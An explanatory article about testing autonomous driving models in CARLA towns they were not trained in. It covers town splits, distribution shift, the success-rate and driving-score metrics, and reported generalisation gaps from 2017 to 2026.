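# Testing driving models in simulated towns they were not trained in

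## What is a simulated town, and how is a driving model tested in one?

A driving model is a system, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands, or into a path that a controller follows. Researchers can train one in a simulated town and then test it in another that supplied none of its training data. The second town is called a held-out town, and this design is called a town split. The model usually scores lower in the held-out town, and the difference is called the generalisation gap. The gap should be small if the model has learned to drive in a general way.

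Most of these tests run in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced both the simulator and the original split between training and test towns in *CARLA*. They used simulation because even one robotic car takes a lot of money and labour to run, a single car cannot gather enough data, and nobody can stage a child running into the road.

### The simulator and its towns

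CARLA runs as two programs that exchange messages. The server contains the simulated world, and the client connects the driving model to it. At each step the client sends values for steering, throttle and brake. The server then moves the car, the other traffic and the pedestrians forward by a fraction of a second, draws the car's camera images from the new position, and returns them with measurements such as speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes the simulated physics, which includes wheel friction and suspension.

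CARLA's *Foundations*, a page of the simulator's manual, recommends synchronous mode for training and testing, in which the server waits for the client before every step. Simulated time stops while a slow network computes its next command, which never happens to a real car. The page's example uses steps of 0.05 seconds, or 20 per simulated second. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* warns against steps longer than 0.1 seconds, because the physics calculation then gets out of sync with simulated time.

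A town is one complete map. CARLA's *Maps and navigation* divides it into a 3D model of everything visible and a road definition file, which lists the lanes, junctions and signs in the standard OpenDRIVE format. The numbered towns differ a good deal. Town01 is small, with a river and several bridges. Town03 has a roundabout and large junctions, Town04 lies in mountains with a figure-of-eight motorway, and Town07 is farmland with narrow roads and hardly any traffic lights. The developers keep Town08 and Town09 secret for a public competition.

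For the first two towns, artists laid out roads and pavements, placed houses, vegetation and traffic lights by hand, and marked the points where cars and pedestrians could appear. They chose from 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models and 50 pedestrian models. The buildings stay the same between runs, but the cars and pedestrians change. The simulator gives each car a random color and selects each pedestrian's clothes from a wardrobe. Weather and traffic density are separate settings, so an experimenter can change the town without changing the weather, or the reverse, which is very hard to do with real cities.

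CARLA now has two release lines. With *release 0.10.0* (2024), the developers moved the simulator to a newer graphics engine, Unreal Engine 5.5, and said they expected the older line, built on version 4.26, to remain in use alongside it. The older line is still changing, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, September 2025) announced a tool that restyles the simulator's images, including the architecture, from a written prompt.

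### Three kinds of driving system

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared three ways of building a driver, and most later work uses one of them or a mixture.

A modular pipeline divides driving among components that engineers build separately. In the 2017 version, one neural network assigned every pixel of the camera image to a class such as road, pavement or moving object, and a second detected whether the car was near an intersection. A planner with hand-written rules then switched between five states (road-following, left turn, right turn, straight across an intersection, emergency stop) and set target points on the road ahead. A standard feedback controller steered towards those points at about 20 km/h. The first network learned from 2,500 labelled images from the training town, the second from 500 images. The engineers also used the training town to tune the controller, which had no neural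 network.

Imitation learning trains a single network to copy recorded driving. The 2017 network received a camera image, the car's speed and a turn command, and output steering, throttle and brake values. It learned from about 14 hours of demonstrations, 80% from an automated driver and the rest from a human. The automated driver used privileged information, which is exact simulator data that a real car's sensors would not provide, such as the positions of all other cars.

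Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) explained in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* why a driving model needs the turn command. As a car approaches an intersection, the same image can precede a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the driver wants to go. No function of the image alone can fit such data, but a function that also takes the driver's intention, given as a turn command, can. At test time, a route planner supplies the command, much as a satnav would.

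In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own driving instead of recordings. It receives a numerical reward at each step, and training adjusts it to earn more. The 2017 system used an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the estimate. The reward amounted to one point per metre of progress towards the goal, with a small bonus for gaining speed and deductions for collision damage and for straying onto the pavement or into the opposite lane. Training took 10 million simulation steps, equivalent to about 12 days of continuous driving.

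### The 2017 town split and a single test drive

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used Town 1, with 2.9 km of drivable road, for training and Town 2, with 1.4 km, for testing. They also split six weather conditions into four for training and two for testing. This gave four kinds of test: training town and weather, new weather only, new town only, and both new.

The experiment also tested new routes through Town 1, which are much easier to set up than a new town. These drives began and ended at points that the training had not used, but they passed the same junctions and house fronts. A network might steer correctly past a building because its training data paired that building with the right steering angle, and a new route down the same street would not reveal this. Town 2 has different textures and 3D models and a different street plan, so such associations no longer help there. Changing the town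 reduced performance far more than changing the weather did.

The comparison between the two towns is imperfect because a model has fewer chances to fail on a shorter route. On the harder tasks, the average route was 770 m long in Town 1 and 360 m in Town 2.

In the hardest of the four tasks, the model had to navigate among cars and pedestrians. The benchmark program placed the car at a start point and set a goal. CARLA's *Driving Benchmark Structure* explains that, in the code, a drive is little more than these two points under a set condition. A planner ran A*, a standard shortest-path search, over the street network and issued a command to go left, right or straight on at each intersection. It gave no distances, lane positions or path to follow, so the model had to find the road from its camera.

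Each drive had a time limit equal to the time needed to cover the best route at 10 km/h, or about 130 seconds for a 360 m route. The model received an image and returned a driving command, repeating this until the car reached the goal or the time ran out. Models were allowed to ignore traffic lights and speed limits. If the car hit a pedestrian, the simulator removed the pedestrian, placed a new one elsewhere and continued the drive. Each combination of task, town and weather group consisted of 25 drives.

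### Closed-loop and open-loop testing

The drive just described is a closed-loop test: the model controls the car, so its own actions determine what the camera records next. An open-loop test is much cheaper. The experimenter takes a recording of someone else's driving, shows the model each image, and measures how far its answer lies from what the recorded driver did. The car never moves. For steering angles the usual measure is the mean squared error,

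(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)²,

where N is the number of images, aᵢ the recorded angle and âᵢ the model's.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) checked whether a model's prediction error on recordings predicts how well it drives. They trained 45 models of different designs on data from Town 1, measured each one's error on recordings, and then let it drive, both in Town 1 and in Town 2 under unfamiliar weather. Error was only weakly related to driving quality. Two models with the same error could differ dramatically on the road, and a network with very low error could be "catastrophically bad at actual driving".

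Part of the reason is that an average discards the order of the mistakes. Suppose that one model's steering errors over four successive images are +1, −1, +1 and −1 degrees, and another's are +1, +1, +1 and +1. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but the first car wobbles around the correct line, while the second keeps turning to one side and will leave the road if nothing corrects it. Codevilla and colleagues therefore tried a measure that adds up the signed errors over time, weighted by speed, and then takes the size of the total. At constant speed, the first car's errors cancel out, while the second's add up. The best of their alternative measures correlated with driving quality more than 60% better than squared error did. Recordings from cameras turned 30 degrees to the side also made better test material than those from the forward camera alone.

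The experiment was limited because the networks were small by present standards and predicted only steering, while the automated expert supplied the throttle and brake values. But the wobble argument does not depend on the size of the network, and a low error on recordings is weak evidence that a model can drive.

### Two sources of distribution shift

Another weakness of recordings is that they contain only the situations the recorded driver got into. A competent driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the data contain few examples of a car halfway onto the pavement.

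Some notation helps. Let o be an observation (the image and the speed), c the turn command and a the expert's action. Imitation learning adjusts the parameters θ of a network F so that F(o, c; θ) comes close to a on average over the training examples. The average places no direct constraint on F where there are no examples. Now write P(o | town, driver) for how often each observation occurs when a given driver is at the wheel in a given town. Three cases matter:

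- the training data follow P(o | Town 1, expert)
- a closed-loop test in Town 1 follows P(o | Town 1, model)
- a closed-loop test in Town 2 follows P(o | Town 2, model)

A distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions. Between the first line and the second, only the driver changes. When the model makes a small error, the car drifts slightly off the expert's path and the camera records something rare in the training data. The next error is then likely to be larger, and so on. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes this as a shift between the "off-line training experience and the on-line behavior". Between the second line and the third, the town changes, along with its textures, buildings and junctions.

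A town split compares the second line with the third. Both include the shift that the model causes by its own errors, but subtracting one from the other may not cancel that shift, because the model makes more errors to start with in an unfamiliar town.

The 2017 experiments of Codevilla and colleagues give some idea of each effect. They recorded two hours of human driving in Town 1, and for about 12 minutes of it they pushed the steering off course at random moments and let the driver recover. The network trained on the driver's corrections but not on the pushes, so it had examples of getting back into lane. It completed 88% of drives in Town 1 and 64% in Town 2. Without those 12 minutes of data, it completed 56% and 22%. The 32-point loss in Town 1 cannot come from an unfamiliar place, since the training data was recorded there. The loss in Town 2 was 42 points, which fits the idea that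 the two shifts compound, although with 50 drives per town the extra loss amounts to five drives.

Another version of the network shows nearly the opposite pattern. When the researchers trained it without data augmentation, which randomly alters the contrast, brightness and sharpness of training images, it still completed 80% of drives in Town 1 but none in Town 2. It could recover from its own small errors well enough, as long as the surroundings looked as they had in training.

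Reinforcement learning largely avoids a change of driver between training and testing, because the model learns from its own driving, including its mistakes. This does not protect it against a change of town.

### Success rate and driving score

The success rate is the percentage of test drives that meet the benchmark's condition for success, which differs between benchmarks. In the 2017 benchmark, a drive succeeded if the car reached the goal within the time limit, even if it hit vehicles or pedestrians on the way. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported such collisions separately, as part of the average distance between infractions. When the developers released the benchmark as a public tool with CARLA's *release 0.8.2* (2018), they kept the success rate, still based on reaching the goal, as the main measure.

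The driving score puts both kinds of information into one number. It comes from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking for which teams submit systems to drive fixed routes. The score for a route is the percentage of its length that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor, and the overall score is the mean over routes. Under the original rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the factor starts at 1 and every infraction multiplies it by a fixed number: 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores

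80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6.

Quite different drives can earn the same score. A car that drives 60% of the route without fault and then stops for good gets 60, and so does a car that finishes the route but collides with another vehicle once.

These factors have changed. Version 2.0 of the leaderboard kept the two numbers and the multiplication. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* also lists new penalties, for instance for driving too slowly or failing to give way to an emergency vehicle. Version 2.1, in force since March 2025, uses a different formula. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each infraction has a coefficient, and the penalty factor is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the coefficients).

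| Infraction | Versions 1.0 and 2.0 (factors multiply) | Version 2.1 (coefficients add) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The same drive now scores 80 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 38.1, although the driving has not improved. The CARLA team advises against comparing results across versions 2.0 and 2.1.

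The team changed the rule because entrants had found they could score higher by stopping partway than by finishing, since each further infraction cut the whole score by a fixed share. The new formula weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. If the car in the example continues to the end and hits one more vehicle, its score falls from 33.6 to 25.2 under the old rule, and from 38.1 to 35.7 under the new one.

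## What counts as in-distribution in a simulated city?

A generalisation gap is the score on familiar drives minus the score on unfamiliar ones, so its size depends on which drives the experimenter calls familiar. A drive through Town05 at noon under a clear sky can count as either. Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, trained a driving model only in Town05, so the town is in-distribution for their model. Klingner, Müller and colleagues, in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, trained in seven other towns and kept Town05 for the final test. The town is new to their model but the weather isn't, because they recorded all their training data at clear noon. An experimenter studying only weather would therefore call the drive in-distribution, but one studying places would not.

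A short definition covers both cases. Describe a simulated world by a list of factors, such as the road layout, the weather and the number of cars, and let K be the factors that the experimenter has chosen to count. A test is in-distribution with respect to K if

P_test(factors in K) = P_train(factors in K),

which means that the values of those factors, taken together, come up as often in the test as in training. The label says little until someone has named both the training set and K.

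Whether a test is in-distribution depends on its conditions, such as town and weather, taken together. Suppose a model trains in one town only in sunshine and in another only in rain, and is then tested with the weather swapped. Each town and each kind of weather is as common as before, but neither combination occurred in training. The studies below use a looser standard, requiring only that each condition occurred somewhere in the training data.

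### The factors of a simulated world

Road layout covers the shapes of the streets, the number of lanes and the kinds of junction. Most of the roughly 100 reinforcement-learning papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed used Town01 and Town02, which have relatively simple layouts. A model trained only in those towns faces new driving tasks as well as new streets in Town03, where the roundabout requires merging, leaving and almost constant steering. Town04 to Town06 add multi-lane highways.

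Buildings, vegetation and surface textures belong to the map as well, so loading another town replaces them along with the roads.

The 2017 version of CARLA offered 18 combinations of lighting and weather, from two lighting conditions, midday and sunset, and nine kinds of weather that differed in cloud, rain and puddles. Traffic density is a pair of numbers, one for cars and one for pedestrians. A seed controls how the cars and pedestrians appear, and reusing it can reproduce their behaviour.

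The types of road user can change too. Standard CARLA has pedestrians but no animals. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) adds 17 animals to test whether a model that stops for a person also stops for a deer or a pig.

Scenarios and traffic rules overlap because some scenarios depend on another driver breaking a rule, though others are as simple as a parked car blocking part of the lane. In one scenario from standard CARLA, an emergency vehicle takes the model's right of way at a junction. Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car. The rules for the model also differ between studies. Dosovitskiy and colleagues let their models ignore traffic lights, while Saleem and Kim penalised theirs for running a red light.

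Vehicle physics determines how the car responds to the steering and the pedals. Khanzada and Kwon (2026) kept this factor constant in *Dreaming Across Towns* by using a simulated Tesla Model 3 throughout. The sensors could be another factor, since moving a camera changes every image.

A difference between towns matters only if it changes the model's input. Saleem and Kim's model has no camera. At each step it receives 99 numbers: 64 distances to the nearest obstacles from a LiDAR (a laser range sensor), 26 values that describe the planned route, 5 about traffic lights and 4 about the car's own speed and controls. Repainting every house in town would leave these numbers unchanged, so a new texture is not a shift for this model. The LiDAR distances also mattered little, because removing them caused no measurable loss in a world without other traffic. For this model, the main difference between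 towns is therefore the shape of the route ahead.

### A ladder of shifts

Arranged roughly from mild to severe, the changes an experimenter can make are these:

1. **The same route again.** The start, the goal and the weather match a training drive, and only chance variation remains. Khanzada and Kwon used such drives to decide which saved version of each model to keep.
2. **A new route in the training town.** The start and goal points are new, but the streets and buildings are not.
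3. **New weather in the training town.**
4. **A new town built from familiar objects.** The street plan changes, while the houses and signs come from the same stock.
5. **A new town with new objects.** The 2017 test in Town02 belongs here, since that town has its own textures and 3D models.
6. **A new scenario.** For example, lorries or hay bales block the whole road, and the model has to stop and wait.
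7. **Another simulator.** Roads, objects, image rendering and physics may all change at once.

Difficulty does not always follow this order. In 2017 the modular pipeline drove better in new weather than in the training weather. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed this to their choice of weathers, since the pipeline's perception network happened to work better on the test set. The test weather was also only partly new. The training set contained a clear day, a clear sunset, daytime rain and a wet day after rain. The test set contained a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, which combined two conditions that had appeared only separately in training.

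One step doesn't necessarily include the changes in another, either. An experimenter can put a new scenario on a street that appeared often in the model's training data, so one factor may change severely while the others stay the same.

The gap between a model's scores in familiar and new conditions depends on what counts as familiar. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' 2017 results table has a column headed "training conditions", but those drives had new start and goal points, so even these scores included a small test of generalisation. No model was perfect there, even on the easiest task, driving straight along an empty street. The researchers thought this was because the camera images varied, since training covered four kinds of weather and the test drives did not repeat the exact paths driven in training.

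A model might complete 95% of drives on its training routes, 85% on new routes in the same town and 60% in a new town. Its generalisation gap is 35 points when measured against the training routes and 25 points when measured against new routes in the same town. Two studies could therefore report different gaps for the same model and both be correct.

### Which towns researchers have trained and tested in

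Four studies show how much the choice of towns varies.

| Study | Training towns | Unseen towns | Other road users | Routes in the unseen towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | Town01 | Town02 | In one of four tasks | On average 100 to 360 m, about half as long as in Town01 |
| Klingner and colleagues | Town01–04, 06, 07, 10 | Town05 | Yes | Ten routes, each over 1 km |
| Khanzada and Kwon | Town05, 06 | Town03, 04 | None | Six fixed routes per town |
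| Saleem and Kim | Town05 | Town01–04, 06, 07, 10 | None | Random routes of 100 to 150 m |

Each of the eight towns in the table is a training town in at least one study and an unseen town in another. Klingner and colleagues test on Town05, while the two 2026 studies train on it. Saleem and Kim use exactly the reverse of the Klingner split. No CARLA town is inherently unfamiliar, so a score "in Town05" can't be interpreted without the list of training towns.

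Some splits also change route length along with the town. Klingner and colleagues trained on tiny routes, usually under 100 m with a single junction or turn, and short routes, typically 300 to 500 m. They left out long routes because these consist mostly of following the lane, but all ten test routes in Town05 were long. A lower score on the test routes than on the training routes could therefore come from the new town, the longer drive or both. Their validation routes help to separate the two effects because some are new long routes through familiar towns. Saleem and Kim avoided the problem by drawing routes of the same length in every town.

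Khanzada and Kwon wanted to isolate the effect of road layout, so they fixed the weather at clear noon and removed all other traffic. But their model drives from a camera, and changing the town also changes the scenery. In their comparison, data augmentation considerably improved driving in both unseen towns, even though it changes only how the images look. The shift they tested was therefore probably in both layout and appearance. *CORAL* comes closer to testing layout alone because its model doesn't use a camera.

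The model in the same study also receives no turn command. In Town05 and Town06, it can memorize which way each of its twelve routes turns. In a new town, its input may not indicate which turn the route takes, and Khanzada and Kwon acknowledge that the task can be only partly observable at junctions. Some failures in their unseen towns may therefore reflect missing information rather than a lack of general driving skill.

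Training and test conditions can also be split by intersection or road type instead of by town. Delavari and colleagues describe one study that trained a model at a single left-turn intersection and tested it at four others of increasing complexity, and another that trained partly in Town05 and tested on a highway. Experiments like these identify the unfamiliar factor more precisely than a change of town does, but they cover much less of what a driver has to do.

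### Familiar scenarios in a possibly unfamiliar town

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker and colleagues call a route "in-distribution" if its scenario is known, regardless of the town. The benchmark has 200 routes with an average length of 219 m, all in Town13. This map covers about 100 km² of residential, industrial and rural land, and CARLA provides it for validation (checking a model during development). The routes form 100 pairs, each with the same location and traffic settings. In each pair, the in-distribution route uses standard CARLA content, and the other adds a single change.

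It is less clear whether the models had also been trained on the test town, Town13. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models but do not state which of them had trained there. They used versions of TCP and UniAD trained on the dataset of Bench2Drive, an earlier CARLA benchmark, and trained networks supplied by the original developers for the other five. The new benchmark's rules do not settle the question, since they forbid training on its new routes, scenario definitions and objects but not on other data from the same map.

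If a model never drove in Town13 during training, its in-distribution score there already measures how it drives in a new town. Comparing these scores between two models could then favour the one that trained in Town13. The drop in score within a pair is safer evidence, because both halves of the pair use the same place. Even so, a model that already has trouble with the streets might cope worse when a new scenario is added.

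The unchanged routes also differ in how closely they match the changed ones. Where the change is a car parked at an odd angle, the matching route has CARLA's standard parked car, so both routes require steering round an obstacle. Where the change is a completely blocked road, the matching route has no scenario at all. The model only has to follow the road there, whereas on the blocked route it must stop and wait 60 seconds until the obstacle disappears. The drop in performance for such a pair therefore reflects both an unfamiliar situation and a harder task. The harder task is feasible, since a rule-based driver with privileged information, which Gerstenecker and colleagues extended to handle the new scenarios, succeeded on nearly all changed and unchanged routes.

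### Measuring the distance between towns

A measure of how far one town lies from another would make it easier to compare gaps between studies. One possibility is to see how well a classifier can guess the town from an image. Suppose the images come equally often from two towns, with P and Q as the probability distributions of images in each. The best possible classifier picks the town in which the given image is more likely, and it is right with probability

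½ (1 + TV(P, Q)).

Here TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. If the towns look identical, TV is 0 and the classifier is right half the time. If no image could come from both, TV is 1 and the classifier is always right. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a distance of 0.5. A real network may be less accurate than the best classifier, so the distance calculated from its accuracy on a large set of fresh images tends to be too low.

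Khanzada and Kwon built a classifier of this kind, though for another purpose. A small network takes some of the driving model's internal features and predicts whether they came from Town05 or Town06. Training improves these predictions while adjusting the features to make the town harder to predict. The researchers also tracked how predictable the town remained, which they describe as a sanity check on the training and not as evidence about Town03 or Town04, from which the classifier received no data. Low predictability would not show that Town05 and Town06 are similar either, since the training is designed to remove the differences from the features.

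Even a classifier trained on the right pair of towns would be an imperfect guide to how hard a town is to drive in. It might tell the towns apart by the colour of their houses, which doesn't affect where the car should go, so it could perfectly distinguish two towns that are equally easy to drive in.

Distances between image features would also give a rough measure of how different two towns look. Khanzada and Kwon compute such features by running each camera image through OpenCLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which turns the image into 512 numbers. They use these numbers only as a training target, which the driving model learns to predict for the next five steps.

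For road shape, a simple statistic is how often a route turns. Klingner and colleagues report the share of each manoeuvre in their data, and adding left and right turns together gives the following:

| Routes | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Largest training set, seven towns | 17.3% |
| Tiny validation routes in familiar towns (set of 160) | 34.4% |
| Long validation routes in familiar towns (set of 12) | 11.1% |
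| Long test routes in Town05 | 10.0% |

In their share of turns, the long routes through familiar towns are much closer to the Town05 test than to the tiny routes through those same towns. This share depends heavily on how the experimenter draws the routes, so it can reveal a difference between towns only if the routes in both are of similar length.

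## How much worse do models drive in a town they have not seen?

In the first CARLA experiment, every model's success rate on the two hardest tasks fell by more than half in a new town. Within two years, the best model's success rate on the same tasks barely fell. The size of the drop depends on the model, the weather, the simulator release and the length of the routes.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested their three models on four tasks. In the easiest, the goal lay straight ahead on an empty street. The second task added one turn, the third (navigation) allowed a goal anywhere in town, and the fourth added cars and pedestrians. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the goal in time.

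| Task | Model | Town01, training weather | Town01, new weather | Town02, training weather | Town02, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Modular pipeline | 98 | 100 | 92 | 50 |
| | Imitation learning | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 89 | 86 | 74 | 68 |
| One turn | Modular pipeline | 82 | 95 | 61 | 50 |
| | Imitation learning | 89 | 90 | 59 | 48 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 34 | 16 | 12 | 20 |
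| Navigation | Modular pipeline | 80 | 94 | 24 | 47 |
| | Imitation learning | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 14 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Navigation with traffic | Modular pipeline | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| | Imitation learning | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In navigation without traffic, the success rate of imitation learning fell from 86% in Town01, the training town, to 40% in Town02, the new town. The modular pipeline fell from 80% to 24%, and reinforcement learning from 14% to 3%. When only the weather was new, imitation learning's success rate was 84%.

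The loss grew with the difficulty of the route. On straight roads, the imitation network did as well in Town02 as in its training town. Its success rate was 30 percentage points lower in Town02 on routes with one turn, and 46 points lower in the navigation task. Errors at successive turns may explain much of this. A car that gets through one turn 59% of the time would get through two in a row about 35% of the time (0.59²), which is close to the network's 40% success rate in navigation. A test that uses only short, simple routes can therefore miss most of the gap.

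Since the Town02 routes were about half as long, the success rates probably understate how much worse the models drove there. The distance driven between infractions depends less on route length. In navigation with traffic, the imitation network strayed into the opposite lane once every 33.4 km in Town01 and once every 1.12 km in Town02, about 30 times as often. It hit static objects 13 times as often and pedestrians more than three times as often.

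Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed the greater difficulty of a new town, compared with new weather, to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. A network trained on the same street in sunshine and in rain has to rely on features that are recognizable in both, but it can still rely on the house fronts of Town01, which never change. The researchers expected training in more varied surroundings to help, but they could not check this with only one town for training and one for testing.

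Their explanation fits imitation learning best. Reinforcement learning also trained in varied weather, yet it fell from 14% to 2% in new weather, which was as bad as its result in the new town. The researchers suggested that this model may also have done poorly because it was trained without data augmentation and without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them.

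### Points and relative gaps

Write F for a model's score in familiar conditions and N for its score in new ones. The gap in points is F − N. The relative gap is (F − N) / F, the share of the familiar score that the model loses. The two can rank models in opposite orders, as the 2017 navigation results show:

| Model | Familiar town | New town | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
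| Imitation learning | 86% | 40% | 46 | 53% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14% | 3% | 11 | 79% |

By points, reinforcement learning generalised far better. By the relative gap, it generalised worse.

The gap in points measures how many more drives a model fails in the new town, which was 46 in every hundred for the imitation network. This measure favours weak models, because a model that starts at 14% can't lose more than 14 points. The relative gap corrects for that by dividing by the familiar score, but it becomes unstable when that score is low. If the reinforcement-learning model had completed 6% of drives in Town02 instead of 3%, its relative gap would have dropped from 79% to 57%. Quoting both scores alongside either gap is safest.

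### The gap also depends on the weather

In Town02, new weather made driving harder on straight roads but, unexpectedly, easier in navigation. The pipeline completed 92% of straight-road drives in the training weather and 50% in new weather. In navigation, its completion rate rose from 24% to 47%, and the other two models also improved slightly.

The same thing happened two years later with CILRS, the imitation-learning model introduced in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. It has a deeper network than the 2017 model and also learns to predict the car's speed from the image. In navigation with traffic, it scored 66% in Town02 and 90% in Town02 with new weather. Of the six models compared on this task, including the 2017 imitation network, five did better when both town and weather changed than when only the town changed, and the sixth scored 64% in both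 cases.

Chance may have contributed to the pattern in 2017. The stated 25 drives per condition can only produce percentages that are multiples of 4, so the 47% must come from a different number of drives. The pattern appeared again in 2019, which suggests that chance doesn't fully explain it.

A more likely reason is that the new weather was different but not harder. The pipeline drove 14 points better in the new weather in Town01 and 23 points better in Town02. The researchers called its performance "bimodal" because it works well if its perception network finds the road and fails completely otherwise. A moderate change in the image could therefore cause a large change in the score.

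Shadows may also play a part. The training weather included a clear day and a clear sunset, when buildings cast sharp shadows, and the 2019 researchers noted that Town02's shadow patterns differ from Town01's. Cloud would soften these unfamiliar shadows. This is a guess that neither study tested.

The weather can't be the full explanation either, because two versions of CILRS reacted to it in opposite ways. The researchers tested both in an empty Town02 under the rules of NoCrash, a stricter benchmark in which a serious collision ends the drive as a failure:

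| CILRS trained on | Weather in Town02 | Success | Hit a static object | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of driving | Training | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| | New | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| 100 hours of driving | Training | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| | New | 55% | 3% | 42% |

In new weather, both versions hit far fewer static objects. The 10-hour version completed more drives, by nearly as much as its collisions fell, but the 100-hour version failed to reach the goal in time on 42% of its drives.

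The combined condition changes the most factors at once, but it isn't reliably the hardest. The 2019 researchers described it as the biggest generalisation test, though they acknowledged in an appendix that the new town alone was harder for some models. Their main comparison covers only the training conditions and the combined condition, so CILRS appears to lose only 2 points in navigation with traffic, from 92% to 90%. Its 26-point loss from the new town alone is in the appendix.

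Comparing drives in the same weather separates the effect of the town from that of the weather. On this task, CILRS scores 26 points lower in the new town in the training weather (66%, down from 92%) and 6 points lower in the new weather (90%, down from 96%). In navigation without traffic, the 2017 imitation network drops by 46 points in the training weather and 40 in the new weather.

### From 40% to 100% in two years

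Other researchers soon improved on the 2017 scores, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) collected their results for Town02. CIRL (2018) trains first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. CAL (2018) first estimates a few quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead. A 2019 model used an exact depth image from the simulator along with the camera image. The scores below are for the training weather.

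| Model | Navigation | Navigation with traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning (2017) | 40% | 38% |
| CIRL (2018) | 53% | 41% |
| CAL (2018) | 70% | 64% |
| CILRS (2019) | 69% | 66% |
| Camera with exact depth (2019) | 90% | 87% |
| *Learning by Cheating* (2019) | 100% | 99% |

The CILRS figures come from the original paper. The survey mistakenly lists the model's Town01 scores, 95% and 92%, as its Town02 scores.

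In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a camera-based model using a teacher network that had privileged information. They reported the first 100% success rate on all tasks of the original benchmark, although Tampuu and colleagues list 99% for one condition. With scores this high, the 2017 tasks could no longer separate good models from better ones. A model could also score 100% and still have collisions along the way.

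### Scores from different releases

The early part of this progress is smaller than it looks, because the simulator changed too. In 2018 the CARLA team tested the 2017 imitation network again in release 0.8.2, running the whole benchmark three times:

| Navigation without traffic | 2017 paper | Release 0.8.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Town01, training weather | 86% | 83% |
| Town02, training weather | 40% | 61% |
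| Town02, new weather | 44% | 57% |

The gap between the towns fell from 46 points to 22, even though the agent was the same. The odd result in the combined condition also disappeared.

The CARLA team called the discrepancies small and attributed them to randomness and slightly different textures. But a rise of 21 points is not small, and the Town02 result had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points over the three runs, so randomness between runs can hardly explain it. The textures are a plausible cause, since a network that depends on the look of Town01 might gain a lot from a slight change in the look of Town02, but the team did not test them separately. Reinforcement learning scored 11% and 7% instead of 14% and 3%, which cut its relative gap from 79% to 36%.

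The 2019 researchers ran CILRS in release 0.8.4 and compared its 69% with the 2017 network's original 40%, an improvement of 29 points. The improvement over the 61% from release 0.8.2 is 8 points, though even this comparison is imperfect because releases 0.8.2 and 0.8.4 may differ.

Two drives in the same release can also differ. The CARLA team let the simulator's autopilot drive twice on one machine with the same seeds and compared the images. For the first 20 seconds, the images differed only in a few places where textures had loaded at different times. Then one pedestrian walked into another, which made the car wait longer and changed the rest of the drive.

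### Recent results

The two recent studies below use release 0.9.15 and their own tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable with those from 2017 to 2019.

In *CORAL* (August 2026), Saleem and Kim trained a model by reinforcement learning in Town05 and then ran 100 drives in each of eight towns. The model's input includes the next ten points of the route but no camera images.

| Town | Success | Collision | Time off route | Red lights run |
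|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 (training) | 99% | 1% | 0.10% | 71 of 176 |
| Town06 | 98% | 2% | 0.04% | 7 of 24 |
| Town10 | 97% | 3% | 0.83% | 38 of 113 |
| Town03 | 94% | 5% | 1.65% | 58 of 111 |
| Town01 | 93% | 7% | 0.17% | 55 of 121 |
| Town02 | 83% | 16% | 0.31% | 28 of 185 |
| Town07 | 78% | 22% | 2.11% | 31 of 77 |
| Town04 | 68% | 25% | 2.47% | 59 of 179 |

The average over the seven unseen towns is 87%, but the gap ranges from 1 point in Town06 to 31 in Town04. Someone who tested only in Town06 would have concluded that a new town makes no difference.

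The hardest towns were Town04, which has mountains and a motorway, and rural Town07. The car also left its route most often in these two towns. The result in Town02 is puzzling, because the town is small and simple and the car almost always stayed on its route, yet 16% of drives ended in a collision. There was no other traffic, so the car must have hit fixed objects. Saleem and Kim did not attribute the results to any town's layout, because they had no measure of how much the layouts differ.

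The model ran 40% of the red lights it met in the training town and 34% of those in the seven other towns, so this weakness has little to do with unfamiliar places. A drive in which it ran a red light still counted as a success if the car reached its goal.

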